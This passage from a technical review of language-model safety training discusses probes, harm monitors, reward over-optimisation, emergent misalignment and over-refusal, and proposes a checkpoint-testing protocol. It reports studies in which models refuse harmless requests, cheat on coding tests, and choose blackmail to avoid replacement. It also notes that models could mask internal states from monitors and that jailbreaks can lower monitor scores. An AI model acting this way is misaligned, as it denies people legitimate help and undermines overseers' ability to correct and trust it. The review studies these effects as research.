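A fixed probe stops being informative once it becomes a training target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) therefore kept updating its probes as the model changed. The researchers used the probes to reduce harmfulness in two models that seldom refused, and to reduce dishonesty in Qwen3-14B. A KL penalty limited how much ordinary answers changed. Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its general abilities stayed intact.

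Training on internal signals doesn't always destroy them. New linear probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty after training, with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness (0.88–0.89 before training) and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 before).

The new probes successfully classified labelled examples like those used to build the original probes. This shows that the models still represented the difference between, say, harmful and harmless text, but it is weaker evidence that a probe would catch the trained model's own remaining failures. As a side effect of the harmfulness training, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often produced disrupted text or misinterpreted the request, for example by treating a bomb as a kind of recipe.

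### Does a harm monitor add anything to the model's own refusals?

A probe can detect harm well and still be no independent check on the model. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), the score $s$ that a monitor gives a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$s(x) = a\,J(x) + b\,P(x) + \varepsilon$$

$J$ is a judgement of how harmful the request is, $P$ is the model's plan to refuse it, $a$ and $b$ are weights, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Only $J$ can conflict with what the model does. If $P$ dominates the monitor's score, a jailbreak that makes the model willing to comply also lowers that score, so no mismatch appears between the score and the model's behavior.

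To test whether a score reflects the prompt or the model's plan, the researchers used prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score based on the plan would match both models' behaviour on these prompts, which a score based only on the prompt can't do. Across 15 models, activations at the end of the request mostly reflected the request, while activations just before the reply followed the model's decision.

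They then compared 38 activation-based monitors with the models' own refusals on 2,248 reworded prompts. Any monitor can catch more harmful prompts by raising more false alarms, so they set each threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. Latent Guard, an existing monitor, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

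| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 32% |
| Text classifier with the same training data as the probe | 33% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |

The 44% figure is a less clear gain than it appears, because it comes from a reading that follows the model's own decision and depends on counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from partial answers and unusually worded refusals.

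Such a monitor also reproduces the model's mistakes. Gemma-3-12B refused a harmless request for synonyms because it contained the word "murder", and the monitor's reading before the reply also flagged the prompt. If safety training increased over-refusal, this kind of monitor would probably raise more false alarms without any sign of conflict.

Internal readings helped detect harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments. The models refused only 4.7% of these, while most activation-based monitors caught more, up to 26% when they read activations at the end of the request. Mishra and colleagues compared finished models, so they can't show whether safety training made the two kinds of reading more or less independent.

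### Uncertainty over the next token

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, averaged it over the $T$ tokens of each reply:

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} P(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log P(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $v$ runs over every possible token. In 1,000 jailbreak attempts, harmful answers had higher entropy than refusals in all four models tested.

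| Model | Refusals | Harmful answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the higher entropy of harmful answers, compared with refusals, to a conflict between trained refusals and unfamiliar harmful output. A simpler explanation is that refusals use stock wording, while a detailed answer can continue in many ways. Comparing harmful answers with equally long answers to harmless requests would help decide between these explanations. Entropy alone would also be a poor way to detect harmful answers. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a random harmful answer would have higher entropy than a random refusal only about 66–76% of the time.

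The same researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward low-entropy replies. The models' average resistance to 20 kinds of jailbreak rose from 83–96% to 99–100%. Entropy fell quickly during training. After safety levelled off, the models occasionally refused harmless questions. The paper suggests stopping training at an intermediate step.

The fall in entropy could mean that the models refused more often, since refusals already had low entropy, or that they became more certain of every kind of reply. Entropy would become a weaker warning sign only if the models became more certain of their remaining harmful answers. To detect this, researchers would have to track the entropy of refusals and harmful answers separately during training.

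### Calm text and internal states

Written reasoning can also look calm while an internal state pushes the model towards bad behaviour. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who each felt one of 171 emotions. They used the model's activations on those stories to find a direction for each emotion concept. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

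The researchers gave the model coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Strengthening the "desperate" direction made it cheat more, sometimes with methodical reasoning and no emotional language. In a separate test, an early version of the model had the chance to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Weakening the "nervous" direction made blackmail more common, so weakening a state that resembles hesitation can make behaviour worse.

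Post-training changed these states, strengthening the activation of concepts such as "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakening intense ones such as "exasperated". These changes reflect post-training as a whole, so safety training may account for little of them.

Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them. The steering results show that calm text can accompany a harmful internal influence, but the researchers didn't train a model to suppress its expressions and then check what remained. The warning is still a prediction, but it is plausible because retrained probes can often detect a property after the model's behaviour has changed. If the warning is right, safety training that penalises visible hesitation would make reasoning traces less useful to monitors without removing the cause of the hesitation.

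## Is the damage caused by the amount of training or by the way it is done?

Both the amount of training and the method matter, but the method usually matters more. The training data, the loss function and the choice of which weights to change determine how much damage each step does, and the amount of training determines how much that damage builds up. In some experiments, models trained on more data with a better method had fewer side effects than models trained on less data with a worse one.

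### When more optimisation makes the result worse

The clearest case against simply training longer comes from reinforcement learning with a reward model. A reward model is trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, so its scores only approximate their judgement. If training pushes those scores high enough, answers start to score well because of the reward model's mistakes, and their real quality can fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

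Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers that the large model had labelled. They then optimised language models against the proxies and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed these curves:

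$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation pulls the reward back down. Each method has its own values.

The best-of-$n$ curve expands to $\alpha d - \beta d^2$. Its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero at the peak, where $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, where the true reward is $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$. At $d = 4$, the true reward is back to zero. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

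These curves support limiting the amount of training, but for a different reason from the minimum-effective-intervention principle. The principle is based on the expectation that safety will level off while side effects keep growing, whereas in these experiments the quality that training was meant to improve gets worse. The experiments covered general instructions, so they apply to safety training only where it relies on an imperfect learned score.

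The same experiments show that a better method moves the whole curve. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher true rewards. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training a proxy on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of splitting training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model in each round. Under simplifying assumptions, this adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true reward. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 10$, using four rounds instead of one would raise the reward from 4.2 to 7.7 at the same total distance. They did not test this prediction.

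### What later work found about the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to preference methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4's preferences were used in place of the true reward. A quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

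The best stopping point also depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the largest possible gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The best $K$ therefore grows with $\log M$, so doubling the data raises it by only about 0.7.

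The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on $\log M$ and 57.1% for a straight line. Returns therefore clearly diminish, but the two curves fit almost equally well.

Over-optimisation doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the best of more answers can't lower the average quality of those chosen. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, the paper lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline.

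*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an early decline in a model trained on legal reasoning. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, while the reported KL divergence stayed below 0.01. A limit on KL divergence might therefore not have prevented the damage. However, training software often reports KL divergence as an average per token. If that is the case here, the divergence over a whole answer was much larger.

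### Stopping before harmful behaviour spreads

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause emergent misalignment, where harmful behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. For example, after training on insecure code, one model completed a sentence about being betrayed with a threat to kill. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied when this spread begins. Because they studied harmful fine-tuning rather than safety fine-tuning, their evidence can show only that a side effect sometimes appears later than the skill a model is learning.

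They trained 12 open models on 5,400 coding examples, with two random seeds for each, and tested saved checkpoints on 240 unfinished sentences. To separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Seven runs became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies. For each of these runs, the table shows the last checkpoint before the difference became significant.

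| Run | Coding task learned | Last safe step (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 93.3% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 75.1% | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 96.6% | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 87.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 98.5% | 36 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before broad misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

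No single training length would have worked for every run, since the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 and differed even between two runs of the same model. A developer would have to test every checkpoint, and those tests could still miss damage, because a difference too small to be statistically significant can be real. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, so stopping early had hidden at least some of its misalignment from the ordinary test. But the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure copy.

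Early stopping failed in a second experiment, where the models learned to give reckless medical advice. All 12 models became broadly misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. Stopping early enough to prevent this always kept less than 90% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that bad medical advice is too similar to the harms in their test for a model to learn one without the other.

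Over-refusal may resemble the medical case more than the coding case, because refusing harmful requests is closely related to refusing harmless ones that look similar. In the Arabic study, for example, early stopping preserved a real gain in judgement for Qwen2.5-7B, but ALLaM's judgement barely improved even in the first few training steps.

### Distance depends on the method

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicts forgetting, which seems to support the view that the amount of training causes the damage. But their experiments also show that the training method determines how much divergence a given result requires.

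In one study, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with dozens of settings. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while models trained on outside demonstrations lost much more. The difference was largest in mathematics.

The researchers tested whether this was because reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers or because it also makes wrong answers less likely. They compared four methods on the science task, using either the model's own answers or outside ones, each with and without training against wrong answers. The two methods that used the model's own answers changed the model less for the same accuracy and caused less forgetting. Training against wrong answers made little difference.

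Demonstrations can work as well as reinforcement learning if the answers are close to what the model would already write. In a small image task, the model had to label digits as even or odd, and it could do so by naming any digit of the right kind. Many solutions were therefore perfect, and the researchers could calculate which was nearest to the starting model. Supervised training on that solution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This fits the result from Xie and colleagues, who greatly reduced the safety tax of one dataset by having the model rewrite it in its own words.

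KL divergence is an imperfect measure of damage. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52. A developer therefore can't assume that the model with the smallest divergence from the original is the least damaged.

### Explanations instead of refusals

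Kim and Kim provide the best direct comparison of method and amount in safety training. Besides the bare refusals described earlier, they trained the same four models on replies that explained why a request was harmful but contained no refusal phrase. The table shows the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Model | 256 bare refusals | 2,048 bare refusals | 256 explanations | 2,048 explanations |
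|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 84% | 29% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 59% | 25% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 60% | 32% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 80% | 35% | 46% |

Explanations caused less over-refusal than bare refusals at every number of training examples tested. In all four models, even 2,048 explanations caused less over-refusal than 256 bare refusals. A developer who had trained Llama on 2,048 bare refusals could lower over-refusal by 32 points by using only 256, or by 54 points by switching to 2,048 explanations.

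The amount of training still mattered with the better method. Going from 256 to 2,048 explanations raised over-refusal by 7 to 11 points in every model except Llama. In Llama, the extra examples reduced compliance with one set of harmful requests from 6% to zero and barely changed over-refusal, so stopping at 256 would have left the model less safe with little benefit.

Models trained on explanations were slightly less safe on direct requests than models trained on bare refusals. At some training-set sizes, they complied with up to 12% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with at most 2% for bare refusals. But with 2,048 explanations, no model complied with more than 4% in either test. Explanations worked better than bare refusals against jailbreaks. With 256 examples, average harmful compliance across four jailbreak tests was 20% for Llama and 15% for Mistral after training on explanations,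 compared with 25% and 27% after training on bare refusals.

Kim and Kim then investigated why refusal phrases cause over-refusal. They put "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every explanation, and Llama's over-refusal rose from 29% to 56%. The phrase has nothing to do with safety, so part of the problem seems to be that every reply to a harmful request begins the same way. Using 15 different refusal phrases before the explanations, instead of the original ones, lowered over-refusal from 61% to 45%.

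A model can also learn to associate a repeated phrase with a particular word. In another test, only the training replies to requests containing "shoot" began with a refusal. Compliance with harmless prompts containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%. When the refusals were instead paired with one of four other words, compliance with the "shoot" prompts stayed between 88% and 90%.

The content of the explanations also affected how often the models refused harmless prompts. Llama refused 34% of them when the explanations described only "this request" as harmful, but 20% when they named the harmful action. For Mistral, the figures were 31% and 17%. Specific explanations seem to help models learn which requests are harmful, although they also slightly raised compliance with harmful requests.

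### Controlling where the model changes

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to stop unwanted behaviour from spreading during fine-tuning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere, using only about 300 examples of good behaviour.

Adding these 300 examples to the training data did not work, because the model learned good behaviour on them without applying it more widely. Giving them more weight helped, but made the model worse at the intended task. A KL penalty, which let the model change on medical questions but penalised changes to its answers on the 300 examples, did better than more sophisticated methods. Training for longer with this penalty improved the balance further, though some trade-off remained. This improvement is the opposite of what we would expect from a general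 rule to train less.

This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. But they applied their penalty to the same kind of prompts the model was trained on, so it mostly limited how much the model changed. Azarbal and colleagues applied theirs to separate examples, which influenced the direction of the change. The equivalent for safety training would be to let answers to harmful prompts change freely while keeping answers to harmless ones close to the original, as one run in *Safety for Whom?* did. That run had very little over-refusal but lost much of its broader safety gain, so the outcome depends on which examples are protected.

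Dabas and colleagues controlled the change inside the model. Their method, ACTOR, repairs over-refusal in models that have already had safety training, and it changes the weights of only one layer. For each prompt, it sets a target for the layer's activation, $a$:

$$a_{\text{target}} = a \mp \alpha \, \frac{R \cdot a}{\lVert R \rVert^2}\, R$$

Here $R$ is the refusal direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The sign is minus for harmless prompts and plus for harmful ones. A prompt that lies further along the refusal direction gets a larger correction. When the researchers shifted every prompt by the same amount instead, the model began to write nonsense.

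In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ACTOR raised average compliance with harmless prompts on five over-refusal tests from 61.5% to 90.7%, while refusal of harmful prompts fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised compliance to 81.3% with the same refusal rate for harmful prompts. The choice of layer mattered, since training layer 5 or layer 25 instead of layer 13 had almost no effect.

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is not entirely fair, because it used a learning rate 100 times higher. The benefit was also smaller in Gemma-7B, where compliance rose only from 71.8% to 77.0% and refusal of harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 92.5%. But the Llama result shows that side effects don't depend only on the amount of training, because the model received more training and ended up with much less over-refusal.

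*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* limits which attention heads are updated during safety training. It first scores each head by how strongly the safety and usefulness objectives conflict there and how much the model's abilities depend on it. Most of the loss in ability came from updating a small group of high-scoring heads, and skipping them greatly reduced the loss without making the model less safe.

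### A better method can still wear out

The amount of training still matters even when we control where the model changes. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by restricting the internal features that produce it. This evidence again comes from harmful fine-tuning.

The method first used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had changed in a misaligned model. It kept those that could cause misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when reversed in the misaligned one. During training, it penalized any of these features that moved further in the harmful direction than in a frozen copy of the original model. It did not penalize other changes.

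Across six kinds of harmful training data, one setting of the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93%, but incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. With much longer training, misalignment returned, and the researchers found signs that the model had begun to produce it through other features or layers. If protections for safety training fail in the same way, a short test of a new method could make it look safer than it is.

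### Gentler updates

How a developer makes each update also affects the damage. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) studied the reverse problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data makes a safe model less safe. After training on Dolly, a set of 14,400 general instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with about 16% of harmful prompts. Using a lower learning rate, larger batches and more gradient accumulation (combining several batches into one update) reduced this to about 5% and left the model about as useful.

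The gentler runs lasted for more epochs to make up for slower learning. The model saw the data more often in these runs but suffered less damage, so the number of epochs was a misleading measure of how heavy the intervention was.

The researchers reduced the figure further, to about 3%, by averaging the weights during training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \eta\, \theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\eta)\, \theta_t$$

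Here $\theta_t$ is the current set of weights, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the average changes. The original weights still have some influence on the averaged model, much as they did on the merged models in the calibration experiments.

The choice of data had an even larger effect. After training on 50,000 examples from another instruction dataset, ORCA, the model complied with only 0.19% of harmful prompts, even though this was more than three times the number of examples in Dolly. Kim and colleagues judged safety in these tests by searching for refusal phrases, so the rates are approximate. Their experiments also measured how much safety the model lost during fine-tuning, not the side effects of training a model to be safer.

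### Choose the method first

The principle's mathematical form specifies the smallest change to the model that meets a safety target, not the number of examples or training steps. It therefore already favours better methods, because they can reach the target with less unwanted change. Treating "less intervention" as "fewer examples" is a mistake because it leaves a poor method in place. For Llama in Kim and Kim's experiment, using fewer examples would still leave the model refusing about half of the harmless prompts.

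Using less training makes most sense when the developer can't easily change the method. Someone who fine-tunes a commercial model through its provider's service may control little beyond the data and a few settings. Under those limits, Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, while the resulting misalignment fell by 76.5%. Stopping early also makes sense when a reward model is unreliable and no better one is available.

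A developer who can choose between methods should train models with several amounts of each, then compare the side effects of models that have the same attack success rate. Kim and Kim came closest to this experiment, testing three types of reply at four sizes. A repeat should keep the share of safety data fixed.

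## What monitoring would detect the damage?

Developers would detect most of the known side effects if they ran the same broad set of tests on models with increasing amounts of safety training and on control models trained for equally long without safety data. Those tests would have to be larger than the ones in many published studies. Tools that read a model's activations can point to versions that need closer testing, but researchers have mostly tried them on harmful fine-tuning or on models whose safety training had been removed.

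### A protocol for choosing the amount

The protocol below is a proposal. Different studies have used many of its steps, but none of those described so far combined them all.

1. Set the safety target and the largest acceptable side effects before training. A developer who sets them afterwards can pick limits that a favourite model happens to meet.
2. Save checkpoints at widely spaced amounts, from about 100 to 10,000 safety examples. Add extra ones near the start, because Qwen2.5-7B in the Arabic study made nearly all its gains in judgement within ten steps.
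3. Repeat the run with several random seeds.
4. For each run, train a matched control on harmless data, as in the calibration experiment proposed earlier. The side effect of the safety data is the difference between the two runs at the same checkpoint.
5. Run the same panel of tests on every checkpoint, including the controls.
6. Apply the stopping rule, then retrain the chosen amount from scratch and test it on new prompts. The learning rate usually changes during a run, so a checkpoint from a long run differs from a finished short one.

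The limits in this table are only examples, since the right ones depend on what the model is for.

| Test | What to record | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Harmful answers to direct requests, jailbreaks and prefilled replies | At most 2% on direct requests and 10% on the others |
| Over-refusal | Refusals of ordinary and harmful-looking harmless prompts | Up by 5 points |
| Capability | Accuracy on reasoning, knowledge and agent tasks, with refusals counted separately | Down by 2 points |
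| Calibration | ECE and AUROC on factual questions | ECE up by 0.03 |
| Drift on harmless prompts | KL divergence from the starting model | None; a jump calls for more tests |
| Probes | Accuracy and false alarms of the original probe and of one refitted at each checkpoint | Refitted AUROC down by 0.02 |

Drift has no separate limit because a model can change a lot without getting worse. Comparing the two probes shows whether information has moved or may be lost.

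The stopping rule picks the smallest amount of training, $k$, that meets every limit:

$$k^* = \min\{k : U_k(a) \le a^* \ \text{ and } \ U_k(\Delta_j) \le \tau_j \ \text{ for every } j\}$$

Here $a$ is attack success and $a^*$ is its target. $\Delta_j$ is how much worse side effect $j$ is than in the control, and $\tau_j$ is its limit. $U_k$ is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at that amount of training. The rule uses the upper end because a finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small to detect one.

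Suppose the target is 2% attack success on direct requests, over-refusal may rise by 5 points, and the tests give these invented results:

| Safety examples | Attack success, upper end | Rise in over-refusal, upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0% | 2 points |
| 300 | 3.5% | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 4 points |
| 3,000 | 1.2% | 9 points |

The rule selects 1,000 examples. If the target were 1.5%, no amount would pass, because the only model safe enough refuses too many harmless prompts. The developer should then change the data or the method instead of relaxing the limits.

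Only part of this monitoring is established practice. Researchers routinely report attack success, over-refusal and a few ability benchmarks. Matched control runs are rare, and public reports on new models often leave out calibration. Limits set in advance, probes refitted at every checkpoint and the stopping rule are proposals.

Monitoring is more common once a model is in use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers now often have one language model review another's actions and written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published their report, warns in *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

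### How large the tests must be

Suppose safety training lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 78%. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the two models answer different questions, each needs:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.78 \times 0.22\,]}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}500$$

Giving both models the same questions is far more efficient, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong tell them apart. If those make up a share $D$ of the test and the fall in accuracy is $\delta$:

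$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, D}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.06}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}200$$

A $D$ of 6% would mean that the trained model newly fails 4% of the questions and newly solves 2%, a net fall of 2 percentage points. Heavier training usually changes more answers in both directions, which makes the same fall harder to detect. At a $D$ of 20%, the test needs about 3,900 questions.

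The stopping rule can require more questions. At 6% disagreement, showing that the loss is below 2 points also takes about 1,200 questions if the true loss is zero, but about 4,700 if it is 1 point.

Many common tests are too small to detect slight changes reliably. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. MATH500 can reliably detect a fall of about 3 points if 6% of its problems have different results before and after training. If 10% of results differ, XSTest's 250 harmless prompts can detect a change in over-refusal of about 5.6 points. Small tests also can't rule out a low attack success rate. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts could still have a true rate of 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 prompts without a failure. Even then, the result covers only attacks like the ones in the test.

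Larger test sets can't remove the variation between training runs. *Safety for Whom?* reports differences of up to 8 points between seeds on XSTest, so a difference of that size between one safety run and one control proves little. If over-refusal has a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, detecting a 5-point effect takes about seven safety runs and seven controls. Saving checkpoints keeps the number of runs down, since the same 14 runs cover every amount of training.

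### Watching activations during training

Running the whole panel at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so a developer might monitor activations and run the full tests only after an alarm. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues built such an alarm in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) to detect the spread of harmful behaviour after narrow fine-tuning.

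They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model 30 questions under five system prompts that encouraged the trait and five that discouraged it. The difference between the average activations, scaled to length 1, gave a direction $d_t$. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation $\bar h$ had moved along each direction:

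$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = (\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}) \cdot d_t$$

A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs predicted the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. A prediction above 6% triggered an alarm.

The researchers tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from three datasets that they had not used to build it. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and gave false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). An alarm based only on how far the activations had moved missed 24%, and one based on the training loss missed 47%. Harmless training can also move the activations far. Llama's activations moved 72% as far after training on harmless sports advice as after training on dangerous advice, but the monitor's predicted misalignment was only 21% as high.

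The alarm sounded before the bad behaviour crossed the threshold in only four of 24 dangerous runs. It sounded at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in the other four. A behavioural sign might sometimes give more notice. *Emergent Misalignment* reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on flawed medical data, hallucination rose 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour did. With mathematics data, hallucination rose but malicious behaviour never followed.

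The monitor's low error rates also depend on conditions close to those in which the researchers calibrated it. They calibrated it on LoRA runs, and it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when training changed all the weights. It missed every dangerous checkpoint on a larger Qwen model, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and recalibration didn't fix that. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) likewise found that whether harmful training used a particular misalignment direction depended on the fine-tuning method. Developers would therefore need to validate this kind of alarm separately for each method.

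Nghiem and colleagues did not test safety training, and their monitor would need rebuilding for it. Their misalignment score leaves out refusals, so the monitor would have nothing to detect in a model that refused everything. Safety training is also meant to move a model along the harmlessness direction, so that movement alone would not indicate damage. A monitor for over-refusal would have to be trained on runs with known over-refusal rates.

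### Scanning a finished model

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes AMS, a scanner that checks whether someone has removed or altered a model's safety training. For each of three safety concepts, AMS runs 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as one about building an explosive and one about building a birdhouse. It then measures how well the activations separate the two groups:

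$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two groups' average positions along the direction between them, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a group. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and fails below 2. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds. If a trusted original is available, a second check requires the two models' directions to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and their separations to differ by less than 20%.

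In cross-validation on 14 models, the first check was right for 10, or 71%. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 88%, so the check could be no better than guessing. Individual readings are also imprecise. Their typical confidence interval is 3.4 units wide, almost as large as the pass mark. Models with higher separation tended to comply with fewer harmful requests, but the correlation was only −0.546.

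Some modified models pass, including an uncensored version of Llama that had a separation of 5.45 and complied with 97% of harmful requests. Messenger considers this kind of change undetectable from activations alone. A modified Gemma model had a separation of 4.54 and a similarity to the original of 0.84. The paper states that the second check catches such a model, but 0.84 is above the limit of 0.8, so the similarity test alone would pass it.

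AMS tests for missing safety training and does not measure the side effects of too much safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a large rise in over-refusal in a model whose refusal direction barely moved, and AMS's similarity limit of 0.8 would have missed it.

### Tracing a side effect to its training examples

Once a test finds a problem, developers need to know which data caused it. The interpretability company Goodfire studied a harmful behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during DPO. The model began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, although it had refused the same requests before DPO.

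The method in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* has three steps:

1. Collect 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards. Subtract the activations for the old reply from those for the new one, and average the differences.
2. For each training pair, subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one.
3. Rank the training pairs by how closely their difference matches the average from the first step.

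Many of the top-ranked pairs had reversed labels, which marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal. Removing the top 30,000 of about 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%, without worsening mathematics, instruction following or over-refusal. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. The data came from twenty language models, and leaving out the four worst sources cut the behaviour by 84%.

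Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge. Those alternatives worked better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. The retraining results are strong causal evidence, but the method requires a behaviour that someone has already found. Goodfire also tried to discover unknown behaviours by clustering prompts with training pairs. The clusters showed a general rise in harmful compliance, but the researchers don't claim that clustering would have identified the formatting problem.

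The same approach could trace the causes of over-refusal. A developer would collect harmless prompts that the model answered before safety training but refuses afterwards, then look for the training examples that push the model toward refusing them. This use is untested here, but it would show whether a few bad examples caused the problem before the developer decided to train on less data overall.

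### Asking the model what changed

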